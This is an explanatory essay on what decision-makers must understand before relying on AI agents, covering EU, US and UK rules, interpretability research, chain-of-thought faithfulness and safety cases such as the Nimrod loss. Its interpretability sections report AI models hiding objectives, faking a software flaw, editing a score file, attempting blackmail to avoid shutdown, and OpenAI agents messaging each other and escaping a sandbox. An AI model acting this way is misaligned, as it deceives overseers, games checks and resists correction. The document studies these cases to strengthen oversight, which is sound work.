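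The responders in June were much like the director who had memorised the supplier's report. They knew that supposedly separate agents were communicating but did not conclude that the isolation had failed. In July, OpenAI seems to have concentrated on whether the shared service was secure again. The larger question was whether to keep running agents that had already worked around their limits in an environment with the same basic design. This is much easier to see in hindsight, since a large company receives many alerts and most come to nothing, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

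### The argument that it is safe

A director can read a whole safety case without understanding it. One who understands the hospital's case knows that it would hold without the benchmark scores but fail without the claim that doctors catch wrong doses, so they would spend an afternoon on the wards watching doctors sign.

The director also has to notice when a sound safety argument does not apply to their own organization. Barrett and colleagues discussed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 model is not capable enough at scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of its own, to cause severe harm when Google uses it internally. They asked whether a hypothetical robotics company could build on this case if it used the model to write code. The case relied on oversight by Google's own staff and systems, which the robotics company did not have. An earlier review by some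 of the same researchers took "severe harm" to mean more than a billion dollars, whereas the company wanted to keep its losses below ten million. Google's argument could therefore be correct even if the model could cause the company a loss nearly a hundred times larger than it could accept.

The same thing could happen at the hospital in a less obvious way. Suppose the supplier wrote its safety case for a hospital where a pharmacist reads each draft before the doctor does, but the medical director's hospital has no pharmacist on duty at weekends. Every statement in the safety case may be true of the first hospital, but the case doesn't support relying on the system at the medical director's hospital at weekends.

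### What existing rules require people to understand

Regulators required people to understand complicated and dangerous systems long before frontier models existed. Their rules cover some of the four objects well, but tend to place the duty to understand on someone other than the decision-maker.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty. Companies now have to support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomes this as a pragmatic change in *EU AI Act* (2026). The change is understandable, since a company can hardly guarantee what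 its employees learn. But a hospital that offers its staff a decent course may now have met the duty even if its medical director learns nothing from it.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 go further but apply only to "high-risk" systems. Providers must design and document these systems so that users can interpret the output and overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Organisations using them must assign oversight to competent people. The Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A prescribing agent would probably count as a medical device and so fall into the second group.

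These articles place the duty to understand mainly on the people who oversee the system in use. At the hospital, that would be the ward doctors or the pharmacist. The director could appoint them properly, give them time and training, and meet the hospital's duty under Article 26 without being able to say why the hospital adopted the agent.

American bank regulators emphasize argument more. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had been the regulators' main guidance on banks' statistical models for fifteen years. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts must be independent of the people who built the model and have enough standing in the bank to bring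 about a change. A pharmacist who objects to the agent but has no power to stop it does not meet this standard, and neither does a medical director who has that power but doesn't know what to object to.

The guidance also covers models that a bank buys from a vendor. The vendor may withhold the code and the data, but the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance. The director is in a similar position with the agent. However, the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. Regulators also will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. A bank that wanted to use an agent like the hospital's could therefore apply the guidance's principles,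 but would have no guidance written for its case.

The UK's nuclear regulator comes closest to requiring actual understanding. Its Safety Assessment Principles require the company responsible for a site to demonstrate that it understands the hazards and how it controls them. Bloomfield generalises this duty but places it on the people who make the decision. The difference matters because a company's engineers can understand a reactor even if its board doesn't.

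| Rule | Operative words | Objects it covers | Objects it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | "support the development of AI literacy" | None directly, although general knowledge of AI helps with the system | All four, for any particular decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | The system | The choice of question, most consequences of error, and the safety argument |
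| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | The system in its setting, for those who oversee it | The choice of question, most consequences of error, and the safety argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "necessary competence, training and authority" | The overseers' fitness to understand the system | The choice of question, the consequences of error, and the safety argument |
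| US bank guidance | "a clear understanding of a model's limitations" | The system, the argument for relying on it, and part of the consequences | The choice of question, and consequences for people outside the bank |
| UK nuclear principles | "effective understanding of the hazards and their control" | The system, the consequences of an accident, and the safety argument | The choice of question |

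The bank guidance covers only some of the consequences. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly of harm to the bank itself. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred mortgages may hardly affect a bank with $30 billion in assets, but it can ruin the families who lose their homes.

None of these rules requires anyone to justify the choice of question. This is probably deliberate, since few people would want a bank regulator to decide whether a bank should have hired more staff instead of buying a model. But a hospital can comply with every rule in the table and still buy an agent to shorten a pharmacy queue without justifying that choice, so its own board has to ask about it.

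### How much depth each person needs

The people who rely on the agent need different depths of understanding. A ward doctor needs to know very little of the supplier's evidence, but has to understand that the safety argument depends on the doctor reading the draft. An auditor needs to understand that argument most deeply and should be able to find its weakest claim without help from the people who wrote it.

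How deeply a decision-maker must understand a system also depends on the stakes. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say a bank's checks should be more rigorous when a model's purpose is more important and more depends on its output. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a trivial model. In an emergency, it may use a model before finishing its checks if it pays closer attention to the model's limits and restricts its use. This seems sensible, because a director who demanded full understanding before any use would never get the evidence that a small trial provides.

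Barrett and colleagues observe that a safety argument for a very critical decision becomes so detailed that the understanding behind it is likely to be spread across many people and documents. So the higher the stakes, the more understanding the decision requires and the smaller the share of it one person can hold. The decision-maker then has to concentrate on how the parts fit together. At the hospital, the pharmacist may understand dosing and the supplier's engineer may understand the results tool, but the director has to notice that neither has checked what happens when a ward writes a result in the notes.

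If the parts don't fit together, the medical director can make a smaller decision. A director who cannot follow the argument for 200 patients a week may be able to follow one for 20. When Barrett and colleagues tried out their method, the robotics company's decision shrank in the same way, from using the coding agent to paying for better controls and more evidence.

How easily a decision can be undone affects both what a decision-maker has to understand and how much. If a decision is easy to undo, the director needs only a rough idea of how the agent works but has to know the warning signs very well, because nobody reverses a decision until they notice it has gone wrong. If it is hard to undo, the director has to understand more about the agent in advance.

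A decision can also become harder to reverse over time. In the first month, the hospital can switch the agent off and the junior doctors will go back to drafting discharge prescriptions. After two years, many of them will never have drafted one unaided, and the hospital may have cut posts because the agent saved time. The director may still think the hospital can switch the agent off at any time, but the junior doctors would then have to draft 200 prescriptions a week, and many would not have learned how.

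### Whether this asks too much of a chief executive

The chief executive of a large company might reply that no one in that job could meet these demands, because they have only a few hours for each major decision and often no technical training. Passengers aren't alarmed that an airline's chief executive doesn't understand aerodynamics. A little understanding could even do harm if it gave an executive the confidence to overrule engineers who know better. Barrett and colleagues take the problem seriously and describe a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. They leave open what would justify such a chain of deference.

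The objection has some force against the third and fourth objects, because a chief executive cannot reconstruct a long safety argument and has to rely on other people for most of it. When such reliance is justified is a separate question. The objection is much weaker against the first two. Engineers can tell a chief executive how likely a model is to be misused, but they cannot decide whether the company should release it now, release it to fewer people or wait. That decision involves weighing money, competitors, the law and harm to strangers, which is an executive's ordinary work. A lack of technical training is not a good excuse for being unable to say what would happen, and to whom, if the decision were wrong.

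Even for the third object, an executive can often understand what matters most. In early July, it could have helped OpenAI's leaders to be told, in one sentence of plain English, that agents that were supposed to be separate had been leaving each other messages since May. They would not have needed to understand neural networks to ask what else those agents might do. Knowing about the messages might not have been enough, since the on-call staff knew about them in June and let the run continue, but someone who didn't know could hardly have asked the right question.

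The comparison with an airline is also incomplete, because the airline's chief executive relies on engineers who understand why aircraft stay up, and on regulators and accident investigators who have checked their work for decades. With a frontier model, even the engineers may be unable to explain why the model does what it does. Barrett and colleagues remark that it may be useful to understand that one cannot understand very advanced AI. A chief executive can grasp this, and it is a reason to release the model to fewer people or to delay its release.

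## What can be learned about the inside of a frontier model

Engineers often cannot say why a frontier model gave a particular answer, but they can see more of what happens inside one than they could a few years ago. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can now identify some of the steps between a question and an answer, change one, and check whether the answer changes. A supplier may well mention this research to the medical director, who then has to judge what it shows about the model and how much of that applies to discharge prescriptions.

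### The algorithm, the code and the run

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that matters to what they want to know. It is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible to know them all. Even the hospital's lift is epistemically opaque to the director, because the standard is so strict. The more useful part of the definition is that opacity is always relative to a particular person and time. The tool that fetches kidney results may be opaque to the director but clear to the programmer who wrote it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that people sometimes use the word for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans trying to understand it.

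In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing a system's algorithm, knowing how programmers implemented it in code, and knowing how the code ran on particular hardware and data. She wants people to be able to seek the kind their task needs, since they will rarely get complete transparency.

Suppose an agent drafts the wrong dose and a patient goes home on it. The agent's algorithm might be to use the latest kidney result, but the code might sort dates as text, placing 9 March after 10 March and treating the older result as the latest. Or the code might be fine, but the laboratory's connection dropped that evening and only one result arrived. An engineer who finds the sorting fault can predict which other patients are at risk, while finding the dropped connection explains this one error but does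 little to predict others.

The developer has the neural network's code and can record every run, but has no written algorithm for how the network gets from a kidney result to a dose. Much interpretability research tries to recover that algorithm from the recordings. The director can first ask for a log of the records the agent opened for each patient and the results that came back. Producing this log requires no research, and it would expose both of the faults above.

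### Tracing one answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds something to the list, and the final list determines which token comes next. To trace an answer, researchers typically:

1. break the lists into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with something recognisable, such as a mention of a particular bridge;
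2. calculate how much each active feature contributed to features in later layers and to the answer;
3. draw the strongest contributions as a diagram, with boxes for whatever they could not name;
4. change a feature while the model is running, and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

A diagram that has not passed the last of these steps is only a plausible story.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic's researchers in 2025, contains the best-known set of such traces, taken from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's examples came from that quarter, so a reader who saw only those would overrate the method.

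A more recent example shows the strengths and limits of such a trace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The model answered 49 without writing out any steps. Each named box in their diagram stands for a word or number that the model is disposed to produce. The boxes for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order, matching the steps of the calculation. A box labelled "doubled" fed into 42, which suggests that the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation.

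They then intervened to replace "doubled" with "tripled", and the model's answer became 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Replacing 42 with 63 also gave 70 (63 + 7), but replacing 21 with 63 gave 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same number gave different answers depending on which step it replaced, which is hard to explain unless the model was using these intermediate results in its later steps.

The diagram does not show how the model reached 21. Replacing the 4 or the 17 with another number had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen where the method does not detect it. Most of the influence on the answer passed through boxes that nobody could name. Gurnee and colleagues describe such diagrams as a skeleton of the computation and say they are markedly less complete than those researchers drew in 2025. Calculating a drug dose from a patient's age, weight, kidney function and three other drugs takes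 more steps than this sum. Tracing that calculation for one patient would not show that the model calculates the next patient's dose the same way.

### The words a model is ready to say

The labels in that diagram come from a method called the Jacobian lens. Take the list of numbers at some middle layer and call it h. If h changed slightly, the final list would change too, at this token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues measured that effect over a thousand prompts and averaged it into a single table of numbers, J. To read a given h, they calculate

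lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final list of numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt.

The highest-ranked words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" ranks high in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 prompts, each with one unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fit the new word in 54% of trials on the smallest of three models, and in 70% on each of the other two.

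The method did worse with small numbers. In a related experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another and asked questions about it. At normal strength, swapping countries produced the matching answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words did so in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its internal patterns for them may not match the words. In either case, the method is not yet a good way to check quantities such as milligrams.

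A further experiment suggests that routine work can fail to show up in the lens at all. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same information was available for both kinds of task, but only the deliberate kind depended on the part that the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which kind a given task will be. The model might draft a routine prescription in the same way that it continues a paragraph.

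They compare the readable part to the human brain's "global workspace", which, according to one theory, makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The director can ignore the comparison, since the swaps would be just as informative without it.

One of their examples is relevant to the hospital. A user writes that they took a dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and that all their pain is gone. When the dose was a standard 1,000 milligrams, the top words partway through that sentence, before the model had reached the user's question, included "safe" and "maximum". When it was 8,000, they were "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". A version of the model from before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant showed no such words at that point. A similar pattern appeared across ten prompts in which a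 user innocently described something hazardous.

This is good evidence that the model registers a gross overdose of a familiar drug. It does not show that the model would register a blood thinner dose that looks ordinary on the page but is twice the right amount for one patient's kidneys. It also does not show that the warning would affect what the agent drafts. In another experiment, the researchers forced the model to begin its answer with an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then ranked high inside the model, yet it went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

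Anthropic invited outsiders to comment, and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, so the findings are unlikely to be a quirk of Anthropic's models. He was less sure of the finer details. The lens can also show only concepts that have a single-token name, so a reader has to infer "prompt injection" from "prompt" and "injection", and sometimes its top words make no sense.

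### Searching for a planted flaw

A decision-maker mostly wants to know whether something is wrong with the model, and they can't learn that from a list of interesting words. Researchers can test how well they find flaws by planting one and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, reports such a test. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the automatic scoring system that developers use in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model added chocolate to recipes and concealed the reason from users. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong. The three teams that had the model's internal numbers and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only converse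 with the model, did not.

The three teams that succeeded also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behavior from the model, so three out of four is not a success rate for interpretability alone. The result shows what people can do with full access and several methods, whereas the hospital has only the access of the team that failed.

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to the same model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's word list, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older, simpler lens found neither word in the flawed model. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Someone who did not might well overlook "reward" in a list of twenty-five words that also included "chat"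 and "bot".

They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the readings before the model had written any code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of trouble, so an auditor who tested the model only in conversation would have passed it. Clean readings on medical questions would likewise be weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to write to a hospital's record system.

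Developers increasingly hand audits to AI agents, so the researchers gave one the lens as a tool. It had to judge 18 claims about what had gone on inside Claude Opus 4.6 across six transcripts, and another model marked its judgements out of ten. In four of the six cases it did about as well as an agent with a more expensive tool that describes a model's internal state in sentences. In the other two it did clearly worse, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. However, the correct answers came from the earlier study that had introduced the second tool, so the experiment measured how well the two tools agree. If the second tool was wrong about something, an agent would have gained marks for making the same mistake.

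### What written reasoning is evidence of

Reading a model's chain of thought requires no special tools, but the text is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. The model generates it in the same way as any other text and can leave out whatever determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would say so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

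Those models are old, and the figures should not be applied to current ones, but the problem persists in newer models. In one of the Opus 4.6 transcripts, someone had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the calculator had returned a different answer. Most users would be glad of the correct answer, but a pharmacist tracing an error through the log would be badly misled. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

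Researchers distinguish faithful reasoning, which reports what drove the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which lets a reader catch the behaviour they are worried about. A model's reasoning can omit a great deal and still be monitorable because of how the model is built. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can do before it has to write something down. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it can deliberate for longer only by putting intermediate results into the text and reading them back. On a long task, some of the computation therefore relies on the written reasoning and is difficult to do without leaving traces there, although a short computation, such as the three-operation sum above, can leave none.

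So the director can rely on the agent's notes more for some steps than for others. If the agent has to search twenty documents, its notes will probably show which ones it could not open. The choice between 5 milligrams and 2.5 may take so few steps that the agent makes it without writing out its reasoning, in which case the sentence under the draft is an explanation written afterward. Dehaene and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

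The hospital can check for omissions using the researchers' method. It could invent two patient records that differ only in the latest kidney result and run the agent on both. If the dose changes and neither explanation mentions the kidneys, the explanations are leaving out a factor that affected the dose. The director would learn more about the agent's explanations from fifty such pairs than from the supplier's opinion of them.

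### Internal evidence and release decisions

Anthropic has done more than most developers to present this research alongside its safety tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which an auditor fed the model false search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described invented progress to the user instead. In the lens's output, "fake", "injection" and "fraud" ranked high while the model read the results, so it had probably classed them as an attack rather than overlooked them.

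The audit of Opus 4.6 before its 2026 release produced more cases. In one, the model was asked to find a flaw in software, failed, inserted its own flaw, and set out to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when the model changed course, and "fake" when it began the edit. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the new figures.

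The wrongdoing was visible in the transcripts without the lens, but the lens added evidence about whether the model had made a mistake or had registered that it was faking. The remedy depends on which it was. An agent that enters a wrong kidney result because it misread a table needs a better table, while one whose internal state contains "fake" as it types the number should not have permission to write in the record.

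Internal evidence can also show how far to trust a test. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario where it could use an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Its earlier perfect score had depended partly on detecting that the scenario was artificial. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but harder to interpret than it looks, because suppressing those words also stops the model from writing them in its reasoning, which alone could change what it does next.

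None of this interpretability work appears to have decided whether a model was released. Gurnee and colleagues do not say that any of their readings stopped or delayed a release. The clearest refusal to release a model in 2026 was OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and public accounts of that decision refer to the model's behaviour in safety evaluations. The evidence OpenAI cited when it released GPT-6 Astra was also mostly about behaviour. So far, interpretability has helped developers explain a worrying result or doubt a reassuring one. A director who reads in a system card that researchers examined the model's internals should not assume that anyone was prepared to withhold the model because of what the researchers found.

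### Whether safe deployment requires it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it is unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that could reveal a model's faults, and hoped it would reliably detect most of them by 2027. He reasoned that outside tests cannot rule out a fault that a model has some tendency to hide. The blackmail result gives that argument some support.

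Nanda, who works on the same problem for a competitor, expects less. He wants to use the lens in audits of Google's Gemini models and predicts that it will be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting possibilities that an auditor had not considered. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it were no help in a given investigation, but he says almost no existing interpretability technique does better. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring with their lens would be enough, because a harmful habit that training had reinforced for long enough might run as automatically as the fluent Spanish.

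The two views are compatible because Amodei is describing what safety will require, while Nanda is describing what the tools can do. If both are right, it is sensible for now to restrict what the most capable models may do. Developers would find this less comfortable than either view alone. One could object that a model, like a junior doctor, can be managed by checking its work even if its reasoning is opaque.

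That objection is strongest where someone outside the system can catch the failure. A pharmacist can see a wrong dose on the draft, and a short program can block the largest ones. Amodei's requirement looks too strong for this use, but much more reasonable for the developer. When OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July, the outside check itself failed, and an early warning from inside the model would have been useful even if it also produced false alarms.

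### What the director can use

| What the supplier can show | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log of records opened and results returned | Why a draft was wrong, if the agent had the wrong information | Why the model chose a wrong dose from the right information |
| A traced calculation for one draft | That the kidney result affected that dose | Whether it does so for patients with other drugs or other notation |
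| Lens readings that flag overdoses | A reason to test whether the drafts avoid such doses | Whether they do, and whether subtler errors register at all |
| An audit that found no hidden objective | That the model probably lacks flaws like those the auditors have shown they can find | Ordinary mistakes, and faults in the supplier's own software |
| The agent's written reason for a dose | Something for the signing doctor to check against the record | Whether that reason produced the dose |

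The director is unlikely to be offered what the second and third rows describe. A Jacobian lens needs the model's internal numbers, which neither the supplier nor the hospital can access. The supplier could build its agent on a downloadable model instead. Nanda found that ten short prompts were enough to make a workable lens for one, so making the lens would take little computing, but the hospital would need somebody who could interpret the results. The hospital might also have to accept a model that makes more errors, which would not be worthwhile if the main benefit is a better view of those errors.

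Even with such access, the director should treat a finding about the model's internals as a reason to run a particular test. Suppose the developer reported that the model often fails to register units when it reads a table. The hospital could then write thirty records that give a drug's dose in micrograms, and count how many doses the agent gets wrong. If it got none wrong, the director would have some evidence about the agent on these wards, whereas the developer's finding was about the model in general. If it got four wrong, the hospital could keep those drugs out of the scheme without waiting for anyone to explain the network.

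## How safety documents can exist without understanding

The medical director will never meet most of the people who tested the agent or the model it runs on. The director instead receives documents containing their findings and an argument that these show the agent is safe enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries began writing such arguments, called safety cases, partly so that the people running a plant or an aircraft would understand its risks, but some of those people later signed safety cases they had not read.

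### What safety cases were for

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site in the north of England. Before then, regulators wrote detailed rules and companies complied with them. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal, and the company decides how to meet it and argues that it has done so. Regulators leave the method to the company because it knows its own plant best and because detailed rules tend to lag behind new technology. Other British industries followed, usually after a disaster. Offshore oil companies adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and owners of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

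Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, described a safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* repeats his phrase. On this view, a safety case is for the company's own managers first and the regulator second, because the managers have to act on what the writing reveals.

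The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, still holds something close to this. Its guidance for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), says that a safety case exists primarily to give the responsible organisation the information it needs to manage a plant safely. The people directly responsible for safety should own the case and be able to understand and use it. The regulator also expects the organisation to show that it understands its hazards, and Bloomfield sees the safety case as the way to show this.

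Writing a safety case can show understanding because the writer has to work out why the plant is safe. If a company pays someone else to write the safety case, its managers can have a good argument without having worked through it.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod that had entered service in October 1969, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a lower fuselage compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. All 14 people on board died.

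The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find the wider causes, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some of the ministry's staff. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thinks the conclusions and the naming of those at fault leave no doubt that the review was independent.

The physical cause was most probably fuel that overflowed during in-flight refuelling, collected in the compartment and touched a hot-air duct, which could reach 400 degrees. The manufacturer had run the duct through the compartment in about 1969, added to the ducting in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

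Engineers had spent four years on a safety case that should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Together they produced many documents stating that the aircraft was safe.

The executive summary of the review, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the engineers had listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. But nobody had properly assessed it, and BAE Systems left it marked both "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

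Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed and asked no intelligent questions, and it later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", but he thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

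Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the air and ground crews who worked with Nimrods every day took no part in the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks from the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. In November 2004, another Nimrod's hot-air duct ruptured, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call".

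Part of his explanation is that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record was weaker than it looked, because for much of that time the aircraft did not have its permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force began using it more heavily only in the late 1990s. The ministry was also reorganising, and its logistics organisation was under pressure to cut its output costs by a fifth in five years.

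Haddon-Cave concludes that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the loss. The hazard was already on the list, so his conclusion does not rest on hindsight alone. Anyone at the handover who had asked how many hazards were still open, and insisted on a number, would have learned that the work was unfinished. The medical director could ask the supplier the same question and recognize "40%" as an alarming answer without knowing anything about neural networks.

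### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. A director who blames a faulty clock for short signing times is showing this bias. Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases generally suffered from it. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies".

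The way engineers draw safety arguments may encourage this. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common method, they put the main claim in a box at the top of a diagram and add narrower claims and evidence beneath it. The supplier's engineer, seeing an empty box under "the agent's drafts are safe", will naturally look for something to fill it. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, described a related trap, the "apologetic" safety case, in which a company admits that a part does not work as intended, then explains why this is acceptable, which spares it an expensive redesign.

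Defenders reply that a good safety case does not have to be written this way. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid recommend arguing that the risks are under control, and pointing out where more work is needed, instead of arguing that the system is safe. At the hospital, the writer can support "the agent's drafts are safe" by collecting good results, but to support "for each way a draft could harm a patient, somebody will catch it in time", the writer first has to list the ways. Kelly also thinks that a safety case needs a second person with the skill to challenge it, and that organisations too often lack one.

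Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence considered the new name but rejected it. Some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. This seems worth trying, because a team whose job is to find the worst hazard has little reason to leave it unclassified.

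The defenders have shown that a safety case can counter confirmation bias, but not that safety cases usually do. Habli and colleagues, who support the practice, acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted it because it looks sensible. After the Nimrod reforms, the Military Aviation Authority still found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with no coherent argument connecting them to the claim. But abandoning written arguments would not make the director or the supplier less biased, and it would leave the pharmacist with nothing on paper to object to.

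### What frontier AI developers borrowed

AI researchers usually justify safety cases for frontier models by pointing to nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this justification works only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods. All three work at York, where much of the established practice was developed, so one might expect them to defend it, but their examples are fairly convincing.

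Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers have adopted the definition of a safety case, the diagrams and many of the references, but tend to leave out the work that begins before anything is built. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are one step among many. Most safety cases for frontier models start when the model is finished, and support a decision to deploy it by showing that testers found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues would have developers start much earlier, for instance by considering what to leave out of the training data so that the model knows less about making weapons. They would also have managers ask before development, while they can still choose a different design, whether a more capable model is worth having if its written reasoning is harder to follow. OpenAI disclosed a loss of this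 kind in GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model.

A safety document can also omit the argument connecting its evidence to its claim. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. The supplier would make the same mistake if it wrote "the agent does not overdose patients" and attached 500 drafts in which reviewers found no overdose, without explaining why those 500 patients resemble the hospital's or why the reviewers would have noticed an overdose. Without those explanations to dispute, a reader can do little except accept the claim and the evidence.

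Developers may be unable to supply some of what Feakins and colleagues find missing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that traditional safety work begins by describing the environment in which a system will operate, and that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know that environment. They conclude that whoever builds the application has to describe it. For the discharge agent, that means the supplier and the hospital. Feakins and colleagues' own example has the same limit. Its top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it considers two dangers: a model that conceals its aims and a model that helps people make weapons. A hospital could learn from the argument's structure but could not use the argument to justify any prescription.

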